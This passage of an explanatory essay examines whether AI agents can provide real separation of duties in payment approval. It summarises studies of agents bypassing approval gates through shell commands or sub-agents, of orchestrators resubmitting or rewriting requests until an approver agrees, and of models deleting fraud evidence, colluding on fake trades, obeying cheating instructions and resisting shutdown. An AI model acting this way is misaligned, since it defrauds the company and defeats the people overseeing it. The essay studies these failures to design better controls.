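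In the accounts department, if no agent's account can make payments, no group is sufficient. If the preparing agent can both create and release a payment, it is sufficient alone, so the number is one. If it can only create payments and the approving agent can only release them, the smallest sufficient group contains both, so the number is two.

Suppose the company adds a third agent. If it is another preparing agent, added to clear a backlog, either preparer can send a payment with the approver's consent. More groups can now send a payment, but the smallest still has two members, so the new agent adds no check. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. If the third agent must also consent to every payment, it does add a check, because the smallest group then has three members. They call this authority separation.

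Adding a second approving agent can weaken the approval step. If either approver can release a payment, each payment still needs two agents, but a bad payment has to get past only the more lenient approver.

Chen and colleagues also score how much authority each party has. A party's score for an outcome is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal group that includes it, or 0 if no minimal group does. Its overall score is the average across all outcomes. For this one payment, a preparing agent scores 1 if it can pay alone and 1/2 if it needs an approver. Adding a second preparer doesn't change the 1/2, but requiring a second approver lowers it to 1/3.

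This calculation leaves out the orchestrator. Chen and colleagues count the parties to the operation itself, and treat starting an agent or delegating to it as preparation, unless the operation also needs a contribution from the agent's parent. The payment therefore still scores two, even when one orchestrator started and instructed both agents. This is a reasonable way to measure what a system's permissions require. To find out who controls the payment, though, a company should count the parties that can make each step happen as well as those that perform it. The orchestrator alone may then be sufficient, although a model can reject a bad payment even when its instructions favour approval.

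### Results from three coding agents

Besides Codex, Chen and colleagues applied AuthorityLens to two other coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They tested 13 configurations against the same 599 outcomes. These are the results for some of them, by the smallest number of parties that each outcome needed:

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | One party | Two parties | Three parties |
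|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user or model approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 |

Codex's Full Access mode mainly removes the need for approval. The 279 outcomes that need a reviewer in the two approval modes no longer need one, and the agent gains only two new outcomes.

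OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the agent's ordinary tool for editing files, but the agent can still edit them by running commands or starting another agent that does so. Plan and Build modes gave identical results for every outcome. A payment system would have the same weakness if it stopped the agent that prepares payments from pressing "release" on the payment screen but let it upload a batch of payments directly to the bank.

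Codex had a narrower gap. It recognised a command that forcibly deletes a file and sent it for review. But the agent could open a command session without review and type the same command there, where Codex did not check it. The agent could therefore delete files in its own workspace without the reviewer. It still needed approval to delete files outside the workspace, because a sandbox limited what the session could reach. For payments, the equivalent of the sandbox is a bank that refuses any transfer without the approver's credential, however the request is made.

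An approver with its own tools may be able to do some of the things it is supposed to check. Codex's reviewing model has a "read-only" profile, yet it could bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself. Most involved reading, but in one it cancelled uncommitted changes to a database through a connection that was already open.

The score doesn't reflect how many outcomes a person confirms. This is clearest in the Gemini results, where an almost unattended configuration scores as more separated than one with far more human confirmation. In Yolo mode with Model Review, an AI reviewer checks nearly everything and the user confirms only seven outcomes, but the average outcome needs 1.99 parties. In Default mode without Model Review, a person confirms 473 outcomes, and the average is 1.86.

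Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count every reviewer as a separate party, regardless of its independence or diligence, and point out that people accept most permission requests anyway. They also supplied the reviewers' decisions themselves, to see what would follow from an approval. The scores therefore show whether a reviewer's consent is necessary but not how hard it is to get, so a reviewing model that approves everything earns the same score as one that catches nine bad requests in ten.

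### Asking until the approver agrees

An approver that catches nine bad payments in ten sounds fairly strict. Suppose it rejects a particular bad payment with probability 0.9 each time it sees it, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it rejects the payment n times in a row is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that it approves at least once is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

An orchestrator's chance of getting the payment through is 10 per cent with one request, 19 per cent with two, 41 per cent with five, 65 per cent with ten and 90 per cent with 22. If the log keeps only the final decision, an auditor will see one preparation and one approval.

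Real attempts may not be independent. The approver might always reject the same nine out of ten bad payments and always accept the tenth, in which case repeating a request would achieve nothing. An intermediate case is more plausible. If the approver accepts half of the bad payments with probability 0.02 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.18, the average is still 0.10, but after ten attempts it will have accepted about 52 per cent of them. Repetition can therefore get many bad payments approved without full independence, as long as the approver's verdict on the same payment varies.

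Verdicts varied when Jing asked three models to judge 150 proposed computer actions five times each. Jing told the models to require explicit approval for anything dangerous and set their randomness to its minimum, but repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time. The models also allowed 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations overall, so 90 per cent may be a generous assumption for an approver that relies on its instructions alone.

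An orchestrator can also do more than repeat the request. If the approver says the new bank account looks suspicious, the orchestrator can add a sentence saying the supplier confirmed the change. It can also leave out the document that caused the doubt, or try another model. A language model may do this in good faith, trying to answer the approver's concern.

A human manager would probably become suspicious on seeing the same payment a fourth time, but a copy of an agent in a new session has no memory of the earlier refusals. New sessions help an approver avoid the preparing agent's reasoning, but they also let an orchestrator try again after each refusal, unless the accounting system records the refusals and shows them to the next approver.

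It is better for a refusal to block the whole invoice until someone outside the orchestrator's control lifts the block. If the refusal blocked only the request, the orchestrator could change a trivial detail and submit a "new" payment. Blocking the invoice also holds up correct payments that the approver wrongly refuses. If that happens to 2 per cent of a thousand correct payments a month, someone has to look at 20 of them. The company could allow one resubmission for genuine corrections, which in the example would limit the chance of approving a bad payment to 19 per cent.

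### Splitting the roles and routing around the split

Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents*, part of its Cloud Adoption Framework for organisations introducing AI, recommends having one agent prepare financial transactions and another validate them. Microsoft describes this split as "enforcing separation of duties through architecture", and argues that separate agents with limited permissions also contain the damage when an attacker takes over one of them.

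In the same guidance, Microsoft warns that separate roles don't automatically need separate agents. A single agent can often act as planner, reviewer and executor by switching personas, and Microsoft suggests trying that first unless there is a firm reason to separate them. This is consistent with its finance advice, because a reviewing persona may improve a draft, but an approver is supposed to be able to stop a payment.

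Jing quotes the analyst Kovrr as objecting that agents, unlike humans, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. If the preparing agent can call the approving agent, write its task and pass its answer to the bank, the preparing agent has approved its own request using the approving agent's credential.

One person can also control both roles when the roles are held by humans, as when a finance director tells a junior employee to sign a request. But the employee knows the instruction is unusual, may refuse or report it, and will remember it when an auditor asks. An orchestrator doesn't need to pressure an approving agent, because it can write the agent's instructions before the agent has seen anything and replace the agent if it refuses.

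Microsoft and Kovrr mostly describe different dangers. Splitting the permissions helps when injected text takes over the preparing agent, because that agent has no credential to release the payment. It helps much less when the text reaches the orchestrator, or when the preparing agent can direct the approver. Kovrr would put the proposing and approving identities in different trust tiers, with no delegation path between them. This is stricter than giving them different permissions, and it rules out an orchestrator that delegates both jobs.

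A ban on communication between agents has to cover routes that nobody designed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had found a way to communicate.

ctoadvisor, in *Agentic Separation of duties*, calls the use of many agents on one platform an "illusion of separation of duties" if they share a model, an orchestration layer and a permissions system. The short commentary asks for three kinds of separation: different roles, different models, and different governance, meaning owners, incentives, reporting lines and authority to block a decision. The last of these is what a shared orchestrator usually lacks. A company can buy a second model in an afternoon, but it has to decide who else will be in charge of it.

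### An attempt to enforce the split

Some designers have tried to build the separation into the software that runs the agents. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe one such system from Amazon in *L3M*. L3M is a harness, the program that carries out a model's requests and returns the results. They wrote it in Lean, a language for programs and computer-checkable proofs, and proved theorems about the code showing that some of its safeguards hold.

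In L3M, an agent can act only through tokens for the permissions it has received. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an injected instruction has succeeded and that the model will try to do whatever the attacker wants. Even then, a request fails if the agent lacks the token for it. An agent may pass permissions to agents it starts, but it can't pass on more than it has or grant itself new ones.

L3M also allows only a person to publish the shared instructions for a role, although an agent can edit its own copy. The harness writes each agent's log, and the agent can't rewrite it. When a person approves a build file (a list of commands for assembling software), L3M records a hash, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents. Any later edit changes the hash and cancels the approval.

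The hash would be useful in a payment system, although L3M is not one. An approval to send $48,000 to a particular account should lapse if anyone changes the amount or the account number. Jing found in testing that an early version of the system checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run the replacement. A later version blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse old approvals. The figure rose to 100 per cent when each approval could be used only once.

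For risky actions, L3M uses a second model that has no tools. This reviewer reads the proposed action and the agent's reason for it, then labels the action "safe" or "wild". An unreadable verdict counts as "wild". After a "wild" verdict, the agent can withdraw the action, choose another method, or defend the action in a further round, usually only one. If they still disagree, a person decides, and if nobody is present, the action is refused by default. The agent therefore can't keep arguing for a single request until the reviewer approves it.

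Eisenach and colleagues ran L3M on 37 computing tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer of its shell commands. The reviewer's initial verdict was "safe" about two thirds of the time. When it was not, about nine in ten second rounds ended in "safe". Many of the objections may have been mistaken, since these were ordinary tasks without an attacker. The experiment found that review added about 85 per cent more model calls per attempt, but it did not measure how many bad commands the reviewer stopped. A company relying on such a reviewer would also want to know how often a persuasive defence of a bad action succeeds.

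The reviewer also depends on what the agent tells it. Eisenach and colleagues note that an agent's stated reason can leave out where a value came from. In version B, the agent might not mention that the account number came from an email. Eisenach and colleagues regard the tokens as the real boundary and review as an additional defence.

One of their patterns would help with version B. A separate agent with no useful permissions reads an untrusted page and may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", so even if the page misleads it, it can pass on only one of those words. An accounts department could use such an agent to check whether the account number on an invoice matches the one on file. An attacker's instructions in the invoice could no longer reach the approver, but they could still cause a wrong "yes", so it would be safer to extract the number and compare it by a fixed rule.

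L3M doesn't require duties to be separated this way. Eisenach and colleagues describe several of the splits as optional patterns, and a person can still give one agent both halves of a dangerous combination. Under the rule that an agent can't pass on permissions it doesn't have, an orchestrator that gives one agent the power to prepare payments and another the power to approve them must hold both powers itself. To avoid this, a person would have to grant the approver's permission separately, outside the orchestrator's branch of the system.

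### How to test for real separation

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a proposed design for organising agents, argues that dividing powers is worthwhile only if they can't be combined to get around the rules. In that design, an attacker trying to change the rules through people would have to compromise two separate human identities. The paper also acknowledges that an agent can falsify the information it submits, and then even a perfectly consistent decision rule will return the wrong verdict. A company therefore has to examine both what reaches the approver and who can alter it.

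It can do this on a trial copy of the payment system. A tester takes every credential and power that the preparing agent and the orchestrator have, and tries to get a deliberately wrong payment approved. The separation is real to the extent that the following attempts fail:

1. Changing the approver's instructions. The tester edits its standing instructions, any files it reads when it starts, and the message that asks for approval. Standing instructions should change only with the consent of someone who doesn't control the preparing side, and nothing in the message should override them.
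2. Choosing the evidence. The tester withholds the invoice and puts a false account number in the summary. The approver should fetch the invoice and the supplier's details itself, from records that the preparing side can't edit, and refuse if anything is missing.
3. Using the approver's credentials. The tester tries to release the payment directly, through a batch upload, or by creating a new identity with permission to approve. The tester also gets a correct payment approved, changes the account number and tries to reuse the approval.
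4. Selecting the approver. The tester asks for a different agent, substitutes a weaker model, and resubmits the payment after a refusal. Software outside the orchestrator's control should assign the approver and enforce the limit on attempts.
5. Altering the logs. The tester tries to delete a refusal, and then compares the number of approval runs in the log with the number for which the model's supplier charged the company. If the supplier charged for ten runs and the log shows one, someone needs to find the other nine.

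## One person operating the agents in both roles

A company can stop an orchestrator from controlling payments and still have one person directing both preparation and approval. Suppose a clerk has a preparing agent and an approving agent, which have separate credentials and cannot call each other. The clerk tells one to prepare the $48,000 payment and the other to approve it. In version B, suppose the clerk also put the false account number in the supplier's file.

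A critic could say that this is one person acting twice:

1. The clerk chooses both the preparation and the approval.
2. The clerk doesn't have to persuade another human.
3. Nobody else risks punishment if the theft comes to light.
4. An approver deters theft only if the thief has to involve someone who might refuse or report it, and who has something to lose.
5. The approving agent therefore does nothing to deter the clerk.

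The argument is only about deterrence, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes like the one in version A.

### Choosing a theft without spelling it out

The clerk controls both steps, but people can get a machine to cheat without telling it to. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nature, 2025) paid participants one US cent for each point they reported from ten die rolls that nobody else saw, so someone who rolled a 2 and reported a 6 gained four cents.

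In one experiment, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Of those who reported for themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Among those who used a machine, about 75 per cent were honest when they had to write out what it should report for each possible roll, about 50 per cent when they picked a set of example reports to train it, and about 15 per cent when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Another experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

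A clerk could likewise tell the approving agent to clear supplier payments quickly and not to worry about changed details, without typing an instruction to accept a false account. Stealing $48,000 is much more serious than overstating a die roll, so the effect may not be the same size. But if it runs in the same direction, a clerk with two agents may find stealing easier than one who has to enter and release the payment by hand.

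### Whether the agent would refuse

One reply to the critic is that the clerk does have to persuade the approving agent. Köbis and colleagues tested how much of an obstacle this is. They had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. They paid 975 other people to act as the human agents and gave them an incentive to follow the instructions.

When participants asked for as much cheating as possible on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. In another task, participants earned money and then declared their income, with a 35 per cent tax going to the Red Cross. Models carried out about 60 per cent of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. In the die-roll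 task, the gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions written for machines and vice versa.

The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, which the researchers added to the end of the participant's instructions. In an accounts department, the clerk writes those instructions, so software the clerk can't change would have to add the ban.

These models are old now, and Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks left out collusion. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) gave 16 models a more serious test. Each model monitored messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee found evidence of fraud, went to meet the chief executive, and then wrote that he was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive asked the model to delete the employee's messages.

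The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. In 39 they refused without trying to help the employee, and in 16 they tried to get help. The result depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 tried to get help in all ten of its runs, while seven models deleted the messages every time. A clerk could write instructions much like the ones Rivasseau used.

Many current models resist an improper request from an outsider. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine models in November 2026 as assistants to an auditor. The models made estimates, such as how much a manufacturer should set aside for bad debts, and someone then disputed the estimate without offering evidence. When the client's chief financial officer asked for a lower figure, which would have made profits look better, the models gave way in 2 of 371 trials. When the request came from the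 partner in charge of the audit, Gemma 4 31B gave way in all 38 of its trials and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48. The GPT-6 and Claude models seldom did. A clerk who operates an agent is more like the partner than the client, because the agent works for the clerk.

An approving agent can still be an obstacle to fraud. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), agents ran two rival coffee roasters and had to reach a revenue target or be replaced. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell each other the same amount of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, so that both could record the revenue. The firms made inflated trades like this in all three runs when a second GPT-6 Astra agent ran the rival firm, and in none when Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, also stopped the trades.

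A clerk who operates both agents may be able to choose the approving agent or delete part of its instructions. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants who could select an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Deceiving the agent instead of asking it

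A thief has little reason to tell an agent that a payment is fraudulent, so tests that include clear signs of wrongdoing may overstate how much a model's refusals would protect a company.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) describes tests of eight models in economic roles such as managing a portfolio or setting wages. When the user asked outright for a trade that broke a limit on risky holdings, every model refused. When the models had only a target for returns, two of them broke the limit more than 90 per cent of the time. The models refused less reliably in other scenarios. Across all cases in which the user asked for a violation, the violation rate ranged from 7.7 per cent for GLM-5 to 43.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

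Pleading urgency can also be more effective than open defiance at getting an agent to break a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models that advised employees on purchases covered by an environmental regulation, where certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. In one setup, the prompt described the regulation neutrally and mentioned a small, unlikely fine. When the employee then pleaded an urgent deadline, no model recommended a certified supplier more than 9 per cent of the time. When the employee instead announced that they were overriding the rule, GPT-OSS-120B still recommended one 67 per cent of the time. Instructing the models to obey the law whatever the user wanted helped, but it fully removed the deadline's effect in only one model.

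A clerk can also plant evidence for the approving agent to find. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) told 19 current models to check two chat channels and then report the status of a customer's support ticket. The ticket system listed the ticket as solved, but the researchers had planted chat messages saying it had been reopened. Sixteen models reported it as open, in 47 of the 57 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 was not deceived in any of its three runs.

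In version B, the clerk could post a message saying that the supplier had confirmed its new bank by phone, then tell the approving agent to look for recent updates. A human colleague might believe the same message, but would be a witness to the lie. They might ask whom the clerk had spoken to, and would remember the answer when the real supplier complained about not being paid.

### Refusing is not the same as reporting

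A refusal that only the clerk sees costs the clerk very little, because they can try again, just as an orchestrator can. Reporting is different. The employee in the earlier example had a 90 per cent chance of stealing $48,000 alone, and stood to lose the equivalent of $200,000 if the theft failed. Suppose the approving agent reports the attempt with probability q to someone the employee can't influence. The chance of success falls to:

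p = 0.9 × (1 − q)

An employee who cares only about money gives up when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

200,000 × (1 − p) > 48,000 × p

This happens when p is below about 0.81, which means q has to be above about 0.10. On these figures, an agent that reports one attempted theft in eight would deter the employee even though the agent has nothing to lose, so the critic is wrong to assume that only a person with something at stake can deter a thief. But the employee has to know the agent might report them, and the report has to reach someone who will act on it.

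Some models report improper offers. When the client's chief financial officer in Wang's experiment hinted at a future job for the auditor, the models reported it to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials. When the partner hinted at a promotion, the three GPT-6 models did so 72 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. A clerk who operates both agents doesn't need to offer them anything, so the models would have no offer to report.

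The models in Wang's experiment escalated by choosing one of four response categories. Wang points out that a real workflow would need someone to receive the escalation. If the clerk is the only person who reads the approving agent's replies, a report of the clerk's theft will reach only the clerk.

Reports can also be mistaken. In *ToolAlignBench* (2026), GPT-5-mini contacted someone inside the organisation in 0.5 per cent of runs and Gemma-3-12B did so in 51.7 per cent. These figures combine scenarios with and without wrongdoing, so they don't show how many of Gemma's reports were justified. If an agent reports too many honest clerks, people will probably stop reading its reports.

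### Who else could be punished

The company might also discipline the manager who let one clerk operate both agents. (Whether an agent can itself be held accountable for an approval is a separate question.) But the manager didn't know about the payment and had no chance to object, so the manager's risk of discipline doesn't stop the clerk from making it.

The written record is a better reason to doubt that the clerk is as free as someone acting alone. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. Okamoto and colleagues examined the stated reasoning in 6,743 answers that broke the environmental rule, and 96 per cent mentioned the regulation. If the clerk's instructions and the agent's replies go to a log that the clerk can't edit, a clerk who expects somebody to read it may hesitate to commit fraud. But a planted message or a vague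 instruction would be harder to recognise as fraud.

### Platforms that block self-approval

Software companies already have rules for people who approve their own agents' work. On GitHub, programmers store code and propose changes to it through pull requests, which others can review before the changes join the main program. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can write a pull request when asked. Many projects require at least one approval before a change goes in.

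Under the current rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the user's own approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve it. A more explicit version of the rule applies when "you ask Copilot to create a pull request". GitHub therefore treats approval by the person who asked for the work as self-approval, even if Copilot wrote every line.

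GitLab, a competing platform, achieves the same result in a different way. An agent there acts under an identity that combines its own service account with the human who started it, according to GitLab's *Composite identity*. In its guidance for programmers, *Composite Identity*, GitLab requires its software to name the human as the author of the proposed change, and gives segregation of duties as a reason. By default, GitLab stops authors from approving their own changes, so if the software named the service account as the author, the human who asked for the change could approve it.

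An accounts department could copy this rule by recording who instructed the preparing agent and rejecting that person's approval. To catch the clerk who approves the payment through a second agent, the software would also have to record who instructed the approving agent and stop the payment if the names match.

Comparing only the agents' accounts would not show whether one person operates both agents. In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complains that an approving agent can't approve changes made by the tool's other agents. The user wants to automate small, low-risk updates and suggests giving the approver a separate identity. The same person would then operate agents under two account names.

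GitHub has made it easier for an agent to supply the approval. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a feature, off by default, that lets administrators count Copilot's approval towards the required number. A new change to the code cancels the approval. The announcement lists no exception for code that Copilot wrote. A company that turns the feature on should test whether one developer can ask Copilot for a change and then get the required approval from Copilot too.

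### When two names mean two people

Putting a different person in charge of each role's agent restores deterrence if neither person could steal without involving the other. This requires that neither can change or replace the other's agent, and that the approver learns enough about the payment before the money leaves to refuse or report it.

Suppose the clerk directs the preparing agent and a colleague approves the payment after opening the invoice and the supplier's file. To steal, the clerk then has to recruit or deceive the colleague, just as if a human had prepared the payment. If the colleague has an agent approve payments and looks only at a monthly total, the log still contains two people's names, but the clerk only has to deceive an agent. If the colleague instead let the agent approve routine payments but personally examined any payment to a new bank account, the theft in version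 B would again need the colleague's approval.

Two employees who each operate one agent may deter each other. But if one administrator configured both agents, control of both roles has moved from a clerk to that administrator, who can tell the preparing agent to substitute a new account number and the approving agent to accept it. If the employees see only their agents' summaries, the administrator can steal the money without involving either of them.

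An administrator of ordinary accounting software can sometimes fill both roles by taking over two employees' logins, but those employees may notice payments they don't remember making. People who let agents make hundreds of payments a week can't rely on memory in this way, because they didn't make the payments themselves.

The same problem can arise on GitHub if a company lets each project's administrators turn on Copilot's approvals and choose which files it may approve. An administrator who also writes code for the project can then decide when their own work doesn't need human approval.

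Appointing different administrators for the two agents would solve this, provided neither can change the other's agent. The two administrators may still have the same boss, but this matters less if the boss would have to ask one of them to change an agent, because that administrator could refuse or report the request. Alternatively, one administrator could keep both agents if changes to the approving agent took effect only after someone outside that administrator's control had agreed to them.

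In the last case, a manager owns both agents but never sees individual payments. A rule like GitHub's might not catch this, because the manager doesn't request any particular payment. On GitLab, scheduled automations run without a human user, so there may be no requester to compare with the approver. The manager can steal by editing both agents' instructions. A clerk who forges a letter from a supplier doesn't have to get it past a human either, even though both agents are in the manager's name.

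Giving the approving agent to a different manager would prevent either manager from stealing alone by editing instructions. It would do little to stop the clerk with the forged letter, who would still need to deceive only the agents unless the approving agent referred payments with changed bank details to its new manager.

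## Whether an AI agent can answer for an approval

Suppose the theft in version B succeeds, the real supplier complains that it never received its $48,000, and an investigator finds the entry "approved by agent 2" in the accounting log. If the entry named an employee, the investigator could ask that person why they approved the payment, and the company could discipline or dismiss them. Accountability requires identification, explanation and exposure to consequences, and the entry for agent 2 provides only part of the identification.

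### What the log entry leaves out

"Agent 2" is the name of an account. Hundreds of runs may have used it, and the company may have changed the model or its instructions since the approval. The investigator needs to know which run approved this payment, and which model version and instructions it used. The investigator also needs to know who controlled the run, the model and the instructions in order to find a person. A good log can link the entry to all of these details, and may then identify the approver better than a log of employees who share passwords.

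An explanation has to come from another source, such as the software's record of the run. The record might show that the agent opened the payment form and the preparing agent's summary but never the invoice, which would explain a great deal. If the agent opened the right documents and approved the payment anyway, the record is less helpful, because it contains the model's inputs and outputs but not why one led to the other.

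The investigator could also ask agent 2, which might reply that it compared the account number with the supplier's file. But a new run of the agent has no memory of the approval, so it can only make up a plausible reason from what the investigator shows it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls an agent's explanation of itself a "post-hoc mirage" and urges policymakers to rely only on records the surrounding infrastructure captured at the time. That seems right about proof, but the reply can still be a useful lead, since the investigator can check the record to see whether the agent opened the supplier's file. People also invent reasons afterwards, though an employee who gives an auditor a false explanation takes a risk.

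A person has to accept responsibility for the agent's approvals, for example by agreeing to answer for every payment it approves up to $50,000, because neither the record nor the agent's reply commits anyone to anything. The agreement doesn't explain any particular payment, but it gives the company someone who must find the explanation and who may face consequences if it is a bad one. The person has to agree before the agent starts work, because a manager whose name is first added to the agent's file after the money has gone has not accepted responsibility.

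After a bad approval, the company can close agent 2's account, rewrite its instructions or replace the model. These are sensible repairs, but they are penalties only if the prospect of them affects what the agent does beforehand. Closing the account changes little if the company then starts agent 3 with the same model and instructions.

### A named owner for each agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two ways of identifying an AI agent. Thin identity ties each of the agent's actions to a human. Thick identity identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can direct consequences at it.

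Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user taps "Yes" when an agent offers to speed up their home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out many cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these agents has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorised the connection. With thin identity, the FBI would at least know whom to question. They compare it to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who is behind an account. They expect resistance, since everyone who uses agents has some reason to want their own to be hard to trace.

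Inside one company, thin identity is easier to arrange. The company names a human owner for each agent, and the owner answers for what it does. On one view, this is enough. Employers already answer for much of what their staff do without approving each act, and an owner has a job, a reputation and money to lose. It also works at any volume, because the owner answers for the design of the approval step and doesn't have to read every invoice. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* favours a similar approach, which would place responsibility entirely on the humans who configure an agent, with strict liability (liability without proof of fault), so that a firm can't use the agent's reasoning as an excuse.

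A company can name an owner who controls very little. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", protecting the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the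 operators made things worse. But the designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

The owner of agent 2 may be in a similar position. Perhaps the IT department chose the model, the model's supplier updates it without notice, an orchestrator selects the documents the agent receives, and the owner sees only a monthly total. If the owner takes the blame for version B, the company may never fix the orchestrator.

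However, the operators Elish describes were at the controls when things went wrong, whereas an agent's owner may have written its instructions. If the owner told the agent to accept new bank details without a phone call, the owner deserves the blame. The objection therefore applies only to nominal owners. A company can check whether the owner is able to stop the agent, change its instructions and its evidence, refuse a new version of the model, and see its mistakes. If the owner can't do one of these things, someone else should answer for that part of the system.

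### A human decision for every approval

A stricter view is that responsibility for an agent in general isn't enough, and that a person should decide on each payment. Someone who has looked at this invoice and this account number can explain this approval, and knew when giving it that they would have to. An owner who learns of the payment three months later can explain only how the agent was supposed to work. A person who must decide beforehand can also refuse, which an owner reading the log afterwards can't do. (Some rules require a person's signature in any case.)

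This works well for ten payments a day but badly for hundreds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a loan-servicing agent that wrongly froze customers' accounts after a human reviewer had approved the freezes. The reviewer handled three hundred proposals a day. Over eight hours without a break, that leaves 96 seconds for each, probably too little to read an invoice and open the supplier's file, and certainly too little to telephone the supplier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies Elish's term to this reviewer and treats the approvals as evidence that the oversight had failed. It interprets European and Indian data protection law as keeping the organisation accountable, whoever gave the approval. It recommends fixing the earlier step, where a wrong inference about the customer entered the agent's plan, instead of relying on a tired reviewer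 to catch the resulting error.

Besides the problem of time, the software can narrow the person's choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated drone through ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, and an AI system left participants with six, four, two or one of them, depending on their group. The groups did not differ in how much responsibility they assigned to the AI or its developer, even though some had only one option. Faas and colleagues recommend that designers preserve the conditions for moral responsibility, which include knowing enough about the situation and being able to affect it. A payment screen that shows a summary and an "approve" button, with no practical way to refuse, meets neither of these conditions.

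The two views can be combined. If ten of the day's three hundred payments go to new bank accounts and a person examines only those, that person has 48 minutes for each in the same eight hours. The agents' owners can answer for the other 290. The company then has to ensure that the preparing agent can't decide which payments count as routine.

### Aiming consequences at the agent

Both views put all the consequences on people. Arbel and colleagues think this will become inadequate as agents do more without supervision. They argue that it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart for an employee's murderous rampage, because the employee knew the plan and could have prevented the deaths by not carrying it out. Likewise, an agent's owner may have taken every reasonable care and still been unable to foresee what it would do. The owner may also be abroad, dead or unable to pay.

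Their argument for holding agents liable runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents pursue goals, and change their methods when one becomes costly or impossible.
2. A legal penalty can make a goal harder to reach.
3. An agent that knows about the penalty will therefore tend to avoid what triggers it.
4. This works only if the penalty falls on whatever has the goal.

None of this requires agents to be conscious or to feel fear. The fourth step is why thick identity matters, and Arbel and colleagues explain it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. In one version, Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. Betty doesn't care about Anna, so punishing Anna never deters Betty. In the other version, each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and accept the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to punish both. The law must treat the twins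 as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

The second pair of twins would be a poor choice for segregation of duties. If a preparing agent and an approving agent both aim only to clear the invoices, and neither cares whether it stays in use, suspending one is no penalty as long as the other can finish the work. Giving them separate names and separate punishments therefore doesn't make them separately accountable. It is uncertain whether real models are like this. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when they were told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy and they would never run again. They take this to suggest that some models care about their copies, but a response to one line in a prompt is weak evidence about an agent that approves payments.

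The third step is also uncertain. Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online that shows language models responding to changing legal payoffs. The audit warning likewise stopped GPT-6 Astra's inflated coffee trades. But in both cases the models had the relevant facts in front of them. An accounts agent would have to know about the liability and weigh it against an instruction to clear the invoices by Friday.

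### The Algorithmic Corporation

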